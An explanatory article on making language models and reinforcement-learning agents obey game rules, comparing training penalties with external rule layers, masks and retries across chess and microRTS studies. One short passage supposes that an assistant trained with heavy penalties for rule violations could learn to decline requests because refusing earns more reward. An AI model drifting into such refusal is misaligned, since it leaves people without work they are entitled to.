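# Making a language model follow game rules: training penalties or an external rule layer

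## Why language models make illegal moves, and two ways to stop them

A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token and drawing from those probabilities. Chess games can be recorded as text, so a language model can play chess by continuing the record of a game, with a person or another program reading the continuation as a move. Sometimes the move is illegal, such as moving a bishop through one of the model's own pawns or leaving its king in check.

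Engineers can train the model further with a penalty on illegal moves, or they can leave it unchanged and add a program after it that contains the rules and lets only legal moves through. The same choice comes up wherever a model's output has to obey fixed rules, such as when it must fill in a form in a set format or apply a company's refund conditions. Chess is a convenient place to start because its rules are short and free software can instantly check whether a move is legal.

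### How a language model plays

Testers usually give the model a game record and have it continue the text. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the start of a record in the standard text format, with a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and listed their ratings, followed by "1. e4". The model continued with "e5", the standard reply. To get its next move, he sent the whole record again with the new moves added. Other testers leave out the history and send the current board as a single line of text that lists the pieces row by row and states whose turn it is.

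This procedure has no list of legal moves and no step that checks the chosen text against one. A model may have seen the rules of chess thousands of times in its training text and may recite them correctly on request, but it predicts the recitation and the move as separate pieces of text, and no mechanism forces them to agree. Always choosing the most probable token instead of drawing one at random does not help if that token produces an illegal move.

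*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used predictors that consider at most four tokens of history, and lists as a limitation that they have no access to the state of the game and so could return illegal moves. Large networks see the whole record of the game and do far better. Carlini's model had not produced an invalid move in a few thousand, although by his account GPT-4 could not get through a game against him without making a few. Prediction alone can therefore yield long stretches of legal chess, but it does not guarantee that every move will be legal.

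The model also doesn't select its moves to win. Carlini fed it a game that began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model replied by moving its own king out, which is one of the worst moves available, but Carlini guesses that people tend to play it in such games.

### Rules, positions and good moves

Illegal moves often have causes other than ignorance of the rules. According to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), a model playing chess has to infer whose turn it is, represent where all the pieces stand, select a piece that can move, and move it legally, in addition to handling strategy.

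Toshniwal and colleagues give the example of a game that begins with both king's pawns advancing two squares, then a knight move each, then White's queen's pawn to d4 and a one-square pawn move by Black. White has a bishop on f1. They write each move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so if the prompt ends with "f1", the model's next token is the bishop's destination. Five squares are legal: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model answers g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, because bishops never move sideways. If it answers g2, the move is diagonal but White's own pawn is in the way, and the model has probably failed to track that pawn. In both cases the model might state the rule for bishops correctly but apply it to the wrong position.

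Among the models' illegal answers, mistakes about the type of piece fell by roughly a factor of ten when the training set grew from the smallest size to a larger one. Errors involving blocked paths and exposed kings declined more gradually. That makes sense, since both depend on the positions of several pieces at once, which the model must work out from the list of moves.

How the position reaches the model also affects its play. When Carlini kept the boards in a set of chess puzzles the same but replaced the moves leading up to them with legal but absurd ones, the model solved only about half as many. He suggested that the strange history may have led the model to imitate weak players or disrupted its internal record of the board, but he could not say which. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports a finding by the blogger Dynomight that points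 towards the second explanation. Getting a chat model to repeat all the earlier moves before giving its own was one of the two tricks that improved its play most.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave each model the full board without the move history, asked for the strongest move, and warned that an illegal move would count as a failure. A third of the 1,500 positions were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, a third came from playing ten random legal moves per side, and a third came from a program that placed the pieces at random. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the randomly played positions and 51.6% of the randomly placed ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The last figure is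 partly an artefact of a length limit that cut off many of Claude's answers, and excluding those answers lowers it to 54.3%.

The rules are the same on all these boards, so a player who applied them step by step should take longer on an unfamiliar board but make no more illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues therefore interpret the rise in illegal moves as a failure to apply the rules outside familiar configurations. The rise is good evidence for this, with two reservations. First, the scattered boards differ from the openings in more than familiarity. Their kings are exposed, and a side in check has few legal moves, so a careless answer is more likely to be illegal. The researchers did not match positions by the number of legal moves, which they name as future work. However, part of the rise already appears in the randomly played positions, which look much more like ordinary chess. Second,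 these tests, from March 2026, ran with the models' reasoning at its lowest setting. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers had tested the previous autumn, made illegal moves on at least 70% of the scattered boards with minimal reasoning and still did so on somewhat more than 10% with a moderate amount.

A legal move can still be terrible. On the example board, the bishop can legally move to a6, where a black pawn can take it for nothing in return. Pleiss and colleagues show a board of scattered pieces on which White is in check. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 proposed an illegal knight capture that left White in check. With moderate reasoning, it proposed a different knight capture that got White out of check but, according to the chess engine Stockfish, lost White almost ten pawns' worth of advantage.

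They also compared the models with a player who picks a legal move at random. If an illegal move counts as a lost game, every GPT model they tested with little or no reasoning did worse than this random player, except GPT-5 in the familiar openings. With illegal answers left out, GPT-5's average loss per move in the openings was about a quarter of the random player's, but on the scattered boards it was still no better than random. In *LLM Chess* (2025), which evaluated more than 50 models, only the most powerful reasoning models consistently beat a random player, even though the models could ask for a list of legal moves. Some tests don't separate illegal moves from weak legal ones. Epoch AI (2025), for example, grades models on whether they find the single best move in a position, so both kinds of move count as wrong.

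### The training penalty

In an invented example with the same bishop on f1, a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to b5, a sensible move, and 0.30 to a6, the legal move that loses the bishop. The illegal squares g2 and g1 get 0.15 and 0.05. The model then makes an illegal move one time in five, so its native legality, the share of legal outputs with no rule layer, is 80% per move. If each of forty moves independently carried the same risk, the chance of a game with no illegal moves would be 0.8 to the power 40, about 1 in 7,500.

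A training penalty is a loss, or a negative reward, that the trainer applies whenever the model produces an illegal output during training. In one simple version, the trainer adds a term λP to the ordinary prediction loss, where P is the total probability on illegal moves (0.20 here) and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce this sum.

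Such a penalty lowers the 0.20 but does not bring it to zero, and the reason lies in how the model forms its probabilities. The network computes a score s for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)),

where the sum runs over all options. The exponential of a finite score is always above zero, so every option keeps some probability, however small. The pressure fades as well. Working out the slope of λP shows that the penalty pushes down the score of an illegal move with a force of λ × p × (1 − P). For g2 that is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, times λ. Once training has cut P to 0.02 and g2 to 0.015, the force is down to 0.0147 times λ, about an eighth of what it was.

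Training requires data, computing time and access to the model's weights, so it is not an option for anyone who rents a closed model that its owner does not let customers train. It also requires a way to tell which outputs are illegal, usually a rule checker or labels made with one, though the checker is no longer used once the model is deployed. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) similarly describes training on chess data as compiling the signal of an outside verifier into the model's weights, and notes that this makes a valid answer more likely but does not guarantee one. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) add in *AutoHarness* that further training of the largest models is slow and expensive and can make them worse at other things, such as following instructions. They did not test this, and their experiments include no fine-tuned model for comparison, but an engineer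 who wants a general assistant that also plays chess has reason to worry about it.

### The rule layer

A rule layer is a program outside the model that checks each output and lets only allowed ones through. It does not change the model's weights. It needs the rules in executable form and its own correct copy of the position, which it updates after every move. For chess, both are freely available through python-chess, an open software library that Pleiss and colleagues used to detect the illegal moves in their tests.

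A mask is a form of rule layer that sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before a move is chosen, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. In the example that sum is 0.80, so b5 rises to 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 and a6 to 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. This makes the model more likely to give the bishop away with a6, because the mask scales up all legal moves by the same factor, whether they are good or bad.

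A mask needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully expose. It also has to work on tokens, and a move can take several tokens. Carlini ran into a small version of this problem with castling, which chess notation writes as "O-O" on the king's side and "O-O-O" on the queen's side. When his opponent castled on the king's side, the model continued the text with "-O", turning the opponent's move into a different one. Both strings were legal moves, but nothing marked where the opponent's move ended, and Carlini fixed this by adding a space.

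The other form, reject and retry, checks each finished output, discards it if it is illegal and asks the model again. This works with any model that returns text. If the tries are independent and each is illegal with probability 0.2, then k tries all fail with probability 0.2 to the power k, which is 0.04 for two tries, 0.008 for three and 0.00032 for five. With no limit on tries, the accepted moves have exactly the same distribution as under the mask, 0.625 and 0.375, and the model needs 1.25 tries on average. The table compares the remedies, and its penalty column assumes that training has cut the illegal share to 0.02 and spread the rest over the legal moves in their old proportions, which real training might not do.

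| Bishop from f1 to | Status | Model alone | After a penalty | With a mask | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b5 | legal | 0.50 | 0.6125 | 0.625 | 0.620 |
| a6 | legal, loses the bishop | 0.30 | 0.3675 | 0.375 | 0.372 |
| g2 | illegal | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| g1 | illegal | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| no move found | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |

The formula for repeated tries overestimates the success of retrying when it is applied to an average over many positions. Tang tested RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose model, on chess puzzles, and a single try gave a legal move in 19.3% of positions. If each try independently had that chance in every position, ten tries would give at least one legal move in about 88% of positions (1 − 0.807 to the power 10). Tang measured 50.8%, probably because the chance differs between positions. An illegal rate of 0.20 can mean that one try in five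 fails on every board, or that the model always fails on one board in five and never on the others. In the second case, ten tries leave the failure rate at 0.20. For this reason, some versions tell the model what was wrong before asking again. Lou and colleagues' checker adds a warning about the illegal action to the new prompt, which changes the distribution that the next try comes from.

Printing the legal moves in the prompt is a weaker measure than either form, though it is easy to confuse with a rule layer. *ChessArena* (2025) tested models with and without such a list. The list cut the illegal move rate of Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, from 8.7% to 0.3% in one mode of play. Even with the list, GPT-4.1 made illegal moves 1.6% of the time in one mode and 3.7% in another. The list changes the probability of each move, but the model can still sample an illegal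 one.

A rule layer can be sound, meaning that it never produces an illegal output from any legally reachable position. To be sound, the program must have the correct rules and position, and a reject-and-retry layer also needs a permitted fallback when its tries run out, such as playing any legal move or resigning. Lou and colleagues call hand-written checkers brittle and laborious, since every new game needs its own. This objection has little force for chess, which has long had checkers, but more where the rules are new or exist only as prose.

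### Two questions

The remedy that gives fewer violations may not be the one that gives better play. A correct mask allows no illegal moves, so the open questions about violations are how close a penalty comes to that and how often the program behind the mask is wrong. The effect on play is harder to predict and can only be settled by experiment. Part of the gain is the same for both remedies, because an illegal move often forfeits the game. Illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in one public chess contest, according to Lou and colleagues. Beyond that shared gain, the remedies can affect play differently. A mask keeps the ratio of b5 to a6 at five to three, however good or bad the moves are. A penalty frees 0.18 of probability in the example, which could go mostly to b5, if the training also taught the model to follow the position better, or mostly to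 a6.

A training penalty and an external rule layer can be used together. If the penalty has already cut the share of illegal moves from 0.20 to 0.02, the chance that three independent tries all fail drops from 8 in a thousand to 8 in a million, and the average number of tries needed to get a legal move falls from 1.25 to about 1.02.

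## Penalty against mask in a strategy game

The cleanest comparison of the two remedies used small game-playing agents rather than language models. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards through trial and error. Some agents received a penalty for every invalid action (the paper's term for an illegal one). Others chose their actions through a mask.

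Penalties were already the standard technique, and the programs that had recently mastered the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 used masks. Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. But the papers on those programs described masking in only a few sentences and did not explain why training still works when an outside program interferes with the agent's choices. Huang and Ontañón explained why it does and measured how penalties and masks compare as the number of invalid actions grows. Later studies of masking build on their result.

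### Policy gradient with and without a mask

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the learned rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is a network that scores each action, and the same formula that language models use for tokens turns the scores into probabilities.

Policy gradient is a method for improving such a policy. The agent plays, and for each action it took, the trainer adds up the rewards that followed, usually counting distant rewards for a little less. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make that action more probable, in proportion to the sum. Over many games, actions that tend to precede high rewards gain probability. In symbols, the weights move in the direction

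G × ∇ log p(a),

where a is the action taken, p(a) is its probability, G is the sum of the rewards that followed, and ∇ (the gradient) gives the direction in which log p(a) rises fastest. With respect to the scores, the gradient of log p(a) is 1 − p for the action taken and −p for each of the others, where p is that action's own probability.

Huang and Ontañón work through an example with four actions. All have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), which raises the first score and lowers the other three.

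Suppose the rules forbid the third action. The mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million, before the formula turns scores into probabilities. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. If the agent again takes the first action and receives 1, the gradient is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The third entry is zero because the mask replaced the network's own score with a constant. That score had no effect on the probabilities, so the update does not push it up or down.

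The second gradient is still a correct policy gradient, even though the agent's actions no longer come from the network's raw probabilities. The method requires the probabilities behind the agent's choices to be a differentiable function of the weights, which means roughly that they change smoothly as the weights change. The masked probabilities meet this requirement because, in any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. However, the gradient is for the policy of the network and the mask together, so the procedure does not aim to improve the raw probabilities that the network would use alone.

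A penalty does act on the forbidden action. If the unmasked agent takes the forbidden third action and receives −1, the gradient is (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25), which sharply lowers that action's score. The weights therefore partly encode the rule, but only after the agent has broken it.

### The harvesting experiment

The experiment used microRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, produce units and fight on a square grid. Huang and Ontañón reduced the game to harvesting resources. The agent earned one point when its worker picked up a resource and another when the worker delivered it to the base. A game lasted at most 200 steps. Each side had a base and a worker close to the resources, and the opponent's units stood still.

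An action had eight components. The first was the square of the unit that should act, the second was the type of action (do nothing, move, harvest, return, produce or attack), and the other six were details such as a direction or a target. The agent usually had only two units, so a randomly chosen square had a 2 in 16 chance of holding a usable unit on the smallest map and a 2 in 576 chance on the largest. A larger map therefore increased the share of invalid actions but left the task much the same.

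The mask covered only two of the eight components, the acting unit and the attack target. Masked agents could still issue invalid commands by getting the other components wrong, so the mask was not a sound rule layer. The penalised agents had no mask and received 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action. Every setup ran with four random seeds on each of four maps, for 500,000 steps per run. The table gives the average return (points per game) over the last ten games. Harvesting and delivering 20 units of resources earns 40 points.

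| Map | Usable unit if picked at random | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty −0.01 | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40.00 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 2.0% | 40.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 40.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 17.37 |

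The masked agents reached 40 points on every map. The penalised agents matched them only on the 4×4 map with a penalty of −0.01, and never averaged more than 1 point on the larger maps. The masked agents found their first reward after 250 to 400 steps, or 0.05% to 0.08% of the training run. On the 10×10 map, agents without a mask needed roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps, or 1.57% to 3.43% of the run.

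By the end of training, the agents with a penalty of −1 on the 4×4 map made no invalid unit selections, but they also earned no reward. A test that counted only invalid unit selections would have given them a perfect score.

Huang and Ontañón attribute this to the penalty discouraging exploration. A rough calculation shows how. An untrained agent that acts at random picks an unusable square 14 times out of 16, so at a penalty of −1 it loses 0.875 points per step. To harvest, it has to pick the worker (1 in 16), the harvest action (1 in 6) and the right direction (1 in 4). Even with the worker standing next to the resources, that happens once in 384 tries and adds about 0.0026 points per step. The average penalty is more than 300 times the average reward, so training first reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, such as telling the worker to do nothing. An agent that settles on this habit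 stops trying to harvest and never collects the rewards that could change its behaviour. At a penalty of −0.01 the ratio is only about 3 to 1, and the agents learned the task.

Neither a small penalty nor no penalty helped on the larger maps. With the penalty at zero, agents on the 24×24 map selected an unusable square about 198 times per game, out of at most 200 steps. By the same calculation, a random harvest there has a 1 in 13,824 chance of succeeding. The agents found a first reward early in training, but rewards were too rare to learn from. Agents with a penalty mostly stopped making invalid selections on these maps but still didn't harvest. The mask raises the chance of a random harvest to about 1 in 48 on maps of any size, which fits the nearly constant results in its column.

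With only four seeds, luck may have decided individual runs. For example, three successful runs and one complete failure would give the average of 30 at a penalty of −0.1 on the 4×4 map. But a gap of 40 to 1 on the larger maps is too wide to blame on the seeds. A more serious limitation is that Huang and Ontañón tried only fixed penalties. Their results don't show how well it would work to start with no penalty and increase it once the agent has learned to harvest.

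### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón also trained agents with the mask and then ran them without it. On the 10×10 map, the return fell from 40 to 25.93, and the agents selected an unusable square about 129 times per game. On the 24×24 map, the return fell to 17.37, and they did so about 150 times. Huang and Ontañón emphasise how much useful behaviour survived and describe these agents as significantly better than the penalised ones. This is true on the three larger maps, but on the 4×4 map the agents with a penalty of −0.01 scored 40 with almost no invalid selections, while those whose mask had been removed scored 33.53.

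The remaining score also depends heavily on the rules of microRTS, where an invalid action only wastes a step. An agent can waste well over half its steps and still deliver a fair amount of resources. In a chess contest where the first illegal move forfeits the game, an agent with this error rate would lose almost at once.

The zero gradient helps to explain why some skill survives and why so many errors appear. In the four-action example, suppose training with the mask raises the first score to 3 and lowers the second and fourth to 0, while the forbidden third score stays at 1. Without the mask, the probabilities are 0.81, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.04. The forbidden action has dropped from 25% to 11% only because the rewarded action's score rose, and it is now the second most likely choice. On the 24×24 map there are 574 forbidden squares. If their scores stayed equal, the worker's score would have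 to exceed them by 6.4 to give the worker half of the probability, compared with 2.6 on the 4×4 map. In a real network the forbidden scores also change, because all the scores depend on shared weights, but the training doesn't steer them towards the rule.

A fourth setup, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, used the mask to choose actions but computed the gradient from the raw probabilities. In the example, the forbidden action would receive a gradient of −0.25 instead of zero. These agents scored well, with 40 points on the two middle maps and 38.5 on the largest. On the 4×4 map they scored 59.61 because they learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But their policy changed much more abruptly between updates than that of the properly masked agents, and on the largest map they took 49% of the training run to learn the task, against 18% for the properly masked agents.

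*Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Dynamic Routing Modulation* (2026), a study of agents that allocate capacity in optical networks, describes a related instability. If nothing rewards the raw policy for favouring valid actions, the total probability it gives them can shrink, and the resulting gap between the raw and masked policies makes training unstable. The proposed fix includes an extra loss that keeps this probability from falling, so the agent trains with both a mask and a form of penalty.

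### Later studies of masking

*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) moved from harvesting to the full game, with combat and production. It lists masking as one of two essential additions to a standard training method. Its best agent trained for about 60 hours on one machine and, on a single map, beat every competition program it was tested against.

Five years later, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identified a further way in which training without a mask goes wrong. When an action is invalid in the states that an agent visits, training lowers its score there. Because the weights are shared, the score also falls in states that the agent has not yet reached, including the few where the action is valid and necessary. For a simplified policy, the paper proves that the action's probability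 when the agent first reaches such a state is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push so far. K keeps growing while the network's internal description of the new state resembles its descriptions of the states already visited.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. To descend to the next floor, the player must stand on a ladder and have killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. In agents without a mask, the probability of descending when it was possible fell from 1 in 43 to below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. In masked agents it stayed at roughly 0.5 or above. The unmasked agents received no penalty for invalid actions, which did nothing, but these actions were still worse than the alternatives, and that was enough to cause the suppression. A penalty would make them even worse,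 so by the logic of the proof it should speed up the suppression.

Yet the final scores differed little. With the strongest of three network designs, masked agents averaged 45.6 after a billion steps and unmasked agents averaged 43.9. In a simpler version of the game, unmasked agents scored slightly higher, 19.2 to 18.9. The unmasked agents had eventually reached ladders often enough to relearn the value of descending. In Craftax, between 12% and 19% of actions are valid at any moment, which is much closer to conditions on the 4×4 harvesting map than on the 24×24 one. Training also lasted 2,000 times as long as in the 2020 experiment. The huge advantage of masking in that experiment therefore probably depended on valid actions being very rare and training being short.

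On agents' dependence on the mask, Zabounidis and colleagues found that masked agents gave descending a raw probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible. The agents' return also fell to −0.9 when a learned predictor supplied the mask instead of the true one, but that figure exaggerates the problem. These agents' predictor had never been trained, so a meaningless mask restricted their actions. Huang and Ontañón's test is a fairer measure because it simply removed the mask.

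When the researchers trained the predictor on correct labels for which actions were valid, the masked agents scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. In a separate comparison, agents that trained with a predictor but no mask caught up with the masked agents by 400 million frames. An agent can therefore learn the rules without losing points for violations, provided the trainer supplies labels.

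Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, also object that masked agents still depend on the mask. Their agent schedules jobs on factory machines, and they propose adding to its loss a constant times the total probability on invalid actions, the same λP term as in the simple training penalty for chess. They use this term only for the permanent rules of scheduling. They handle machine breakdowns with a mask alone, because breakdowns are random and give the agent no rule to learn. The division is sensible, but their masking experiment compares only agents with and without a mask, so it doesn't show whether the extra loss lets an agent manage without one.

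Sometimes no mask is available, because checking an action takes too much time or computation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where an engineer may need a long simulation to find out whether a change meets the constraints. They argue that penalties are a poor way to learn such rules. Whether an action is allowed is a fixed fact, while rewards can vary from one attempt to the next, and a penalty combines the two into one number. A learner that records violations as facts never has to repeat one. In their mathematical model, each attempt reveals an exact validity score that depends linearly on d known features of the situation. Real rules rarely give such informative feedback, but under this assumption, a learner that avoids every action it could know to be invalid makes at most d mistakes.

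### What carries over to language models

The harvesting agents began with random weights, and on the largest map almost everything they tried was invalid. A pretrained language model will usually make some legal moves from the start, so a trainer who penalises illegal moves will also have legal ones to reward. Even the small general-purpose model that Tang tested on chess puzzles found a legal move on its first try more than fifty times as often as a random pick finds a usable unit on the 24×24 map. The failure of penalties on the larger maps is therefore weak evidence against using them on a pretrained language model. The 4×4 map is the closer comparison, and there the result depended on the size of the penalty.

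Chess also rules out doing nothing, the escape that over-penalised agents may have found, because a player cannot pass. An assistant that is allowed to decline requests does have that option. If its trainer punished rule violations heavily and rarely rewarded completed tasks, refusing would likewise have the higher expected reward. The game experiments make this plausible but do not test it.

For language models, exploration more often means trying enough different legal moves. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of reinforcement learning in which the trainer samples several answers to the same chess position and compares their rewards. If the model gives the same move every time, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The method lists the allowed moves in the prompt, removes the ones the model has already tried, and samples again until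 the model finds the best move or the attempts run out. A move outside the list gets a fixed penalty and ends the attempt.

Zhang and colleagues point out that as this penalty grows towards infinity, the best possible policy puts no probability outside the list, so the penalty becomes equivalent to a mask. However, training may never reach that policy. In the harvesting experiment, raising the penalty to −1 should have brought the agents closer to masked behaviour, but it produced the lowest scores on every map.

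Huang and Ontañón measured a dependence on the mask that arises when the mask is active during training. Adding a mask to a finished language model does not change its native legality per move, meaning how often it picks a legal move without the mask. If the model is also trained with the mask on, forbidden moves receive no direct correction, and native legality could stay poor or even get worse while every move that reaches the board is legal. It is therefore worth measuring a model trained this way with the mask off as well.

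The unmasked gradient from the four-action example also appears in ordinary language-model training. Each update raises the score of the token that came next in the text and lowers the scores of all the others, exactly as if the model had chosen that token and received a reward of 1. If the text records a legal chess game, the lowered scores include those of illegal continuations, so training on such records can make illegal moves rarer without an explicit penalty.

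## Chess models trained on records of games

Training on game records lowers the scores of illegal moves as a side effect, and with enough records it lowers them a lot. In 2024, Karvonen trained a model with 50 million parameters on 16 million games from the chess server Lichess. About 99.8% of its moves were legal, although it was far smaller than the commercial chatbots of the time. ChessLLM, a language model fine-tuned on complete games, had a reported rate of 99.11% in 2025. Both figures are native legality per move, and neither model was penalized for illegal moves during training.

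### From a rate per move to a rate per game

If each of 40 moves in a game independently has a 99.8% chance of being legal, about 92% of games contain no illegal move (0.998^40 ≈ 0.92). At 99.11% per move, the figure is 70%, so a difference of 0.7 percentage points per move becomes 22 points in the share of games without an illegal move.

Illegal moves probably cluster in certain games instead of occurring independently. A model that has lost track of a knight may go wrong every time that knight matters, and an illegal move is less likely in a common opening than in an endgame unlike any in the training set. Clustering alone would increase the share of games without an illegal move. At a rate of 0.2%, a thousand games of 40 moves would contain 80 illegal moves. These could occur in at most 80 games, or in only ten if they came in groups of eight. The figure of 92% is therefore close to the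 worst case, provided that the games resemble those in which the testers measured the rate.

The rate of illegal moves may be much higher than 0.2% in positions that rarely occur in the test games, and the model's own moves or an opponent's can lead to such positions.

### Steering a model into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, wrote programs that play legal chess against a model and try to provoke an illegal reply. They call a model sound, in the same sense as a rule layer, if no legal sequence of moves can do this. In their notation, s is a sequence of legal moves, W(s) is the set of moves that the rules allow next, and m(s) is the move that the model plays. The model is sound if

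m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s after which at least one legal move exists. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is not sound, while any number of legal games leaves the question open.

A model is sound if it produces a legal move on every board, even if it can't identify every legal move. According to theoretical work cited by Balogh and Jelasity, a learner can in principle achieve this from examples under reasonable assumptions, but no learner can recover the complete set of legal sequences from examples alone. Soundness also depends on how a program turns the model's probabilities into a move. If the program samples from all of the probabilities, the model can never be sound, because every illegal move keeps some probability. In their main tests, Balogh and Jelasity used the most probable token at each step, which at least makes soundness possible.

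The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games of random legal moves. The other three were curated: 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase database, 8 million games that Stockfish played as White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. Random games don't teach strategy, but they include the bad legal moves that strong players avoid, and earlier studies had found that models learn the rules better from random games.

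Half of the models learned by ordinary next-token training, in which the target is the recorded move. The other half learned from a target that contains all the legal moves. Each move consists of a starting square and a destination, so this target spreads the probability evenly over the squares with a movable piece, then evenly over the chosen piece's legal destinations. At the start of a game, eight pawns and two knights can each move to two squares. The target gives each of the ten starting squares a probability of 0.10 and each of a piece's two destinations 0.50, so each of the 20 legal first moves gets 0.05.

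Next-token training lowers the score of every token except the recorded one, so it treats illegal moves and legal blunders that nobody plays alike. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model trained this way on good games cannot tell the two apart. When the target instead includes all legal moves, only illegal moves have a target of zero. A rule checker has to supply that target, which makes this method the closest in the experiment to a training penalty, though it adds no separate penalty for illegal moves.

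The attacking program always played White against the model, starting from the first ten moves of each of 1,000 training games. The strongest attack looked one move ahead. For each of its legal moves, the program found the highest probability the model would give to any illegal reply, then played the move for which that probability was largest. For example, if the most likely illegal replies to three candidate moves had probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.45, it played the third move. A human opponent could not do this without access to the model's probabilities. The baseline opponent picked legal moves at random.

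### Average legality against attack success

None of the 24 models was sound. With next-token training, increasing the training data from 500,000 to 10 million random games cut the rate of illegal moves in unseen games from 3.66% to 0.14%. The lookahead attack still succeeded in 99.6% of games against the model trained on 500,000 games and in 97.2% against the one trained on 10 million. It took an average of 21 moves against the first and about 52 against the second, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Against the corresponding models trained on all legal moves, it succeeded in 99.9% and 99.2% of games.

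An attack also counts as successful if the model signals the end of the game too early. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, these false endings accounted for about half of the lookahead attack's successes. They break the rules, but they would matter less in a match where a separate program determines when the game is over.

The table shows the smallest and largest set of each kind. Its last column uses a variant of the lookahead attack that adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead of taking the largest.

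| Training games | Training target | Illegal moves in unseen games | Failed games against a random opponent | Failed games against the summed lookahead attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | Recorded move | 3.66% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 500,000 random | All legal moves | 4.61% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| 10 million random | Recorded move | 0.14% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 10 million random | All legal moves | 0.15% | 87.4% | 96.7% |
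| 500,000 from Millionbase | Recorded move | 3.60% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 500,000 from Millionbase | All legal moves | 3.29% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| 16 million from Lichess | Recorded move | 0.15% | 10.7% | 48.1% |
| 16 million from Lichess | All legal moves | 0.02% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

Of the two Lichess models, the one trained on all legal moves made far fewer illegal moves in unseen games than the next-token model. But it failed in 91.4% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 10.7% for the other.

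Balogh and Jelasity trace this to the length of the games. They had removed every game longer than 150 moves from the training sets, and many models, especially those trained on large sets with all legal moves as the target, suddenly become unreliable beyond that point. The models use the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each place in the text, and training never adjusts the vectors for places that no game reaches. Against the random opponent, the Lichess model trained on all legal moves lasted an average of 132 moves after the ten opening moves, just short of the limit, while the next-token model lasted 50.

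The researchers regard longer games as a sign of resilience and conclude that training on all legal moves teaches the rules better. But the difference in game length is probably due partly to playing skill. A next-token model trained on human games has learned moves that win, so it can checkmate a random opponent long before move 150. A model that has learned to treat all legal moves as equally good hasn't learned how to win, so its games continue until they reach the limit.

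The lookahead attack on the models trained on random games gives a fairer comparison, because neither kind of model learned strategy from those games and nearly every game ends in failure. With 10 million training games, the model trained on all legal moves lasted 81 moves, and the next-token model lasted 52. With 2 million games, the model trained on all legal moves lasted 35 moves to the other's 28, and with 500,000 it lasted 19 to the other's 21. Training on all legal moves therefore helps, but only when the training set is large.

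Length does not explain all the failures, however. The researchers repeated the experiment with the LLaMA design, which represents places in the text differently, and some of those models could play legally past move 150. Most errors came before that point. Even so, the Lichess model trained on all legal moves failed in 88.8% of games against the random opponent, compared with 22.9% for the next-token model. Training on all legal moves may contribute to the failures by leaving a thin margin for error. If ten pieces can move, the target gives each starting square a probability of 0.10, and an illegal square needs only slightly more than that to become the first choice. A model that gives 0.60 to one strong move can tolerate much larger errors elsewhere.

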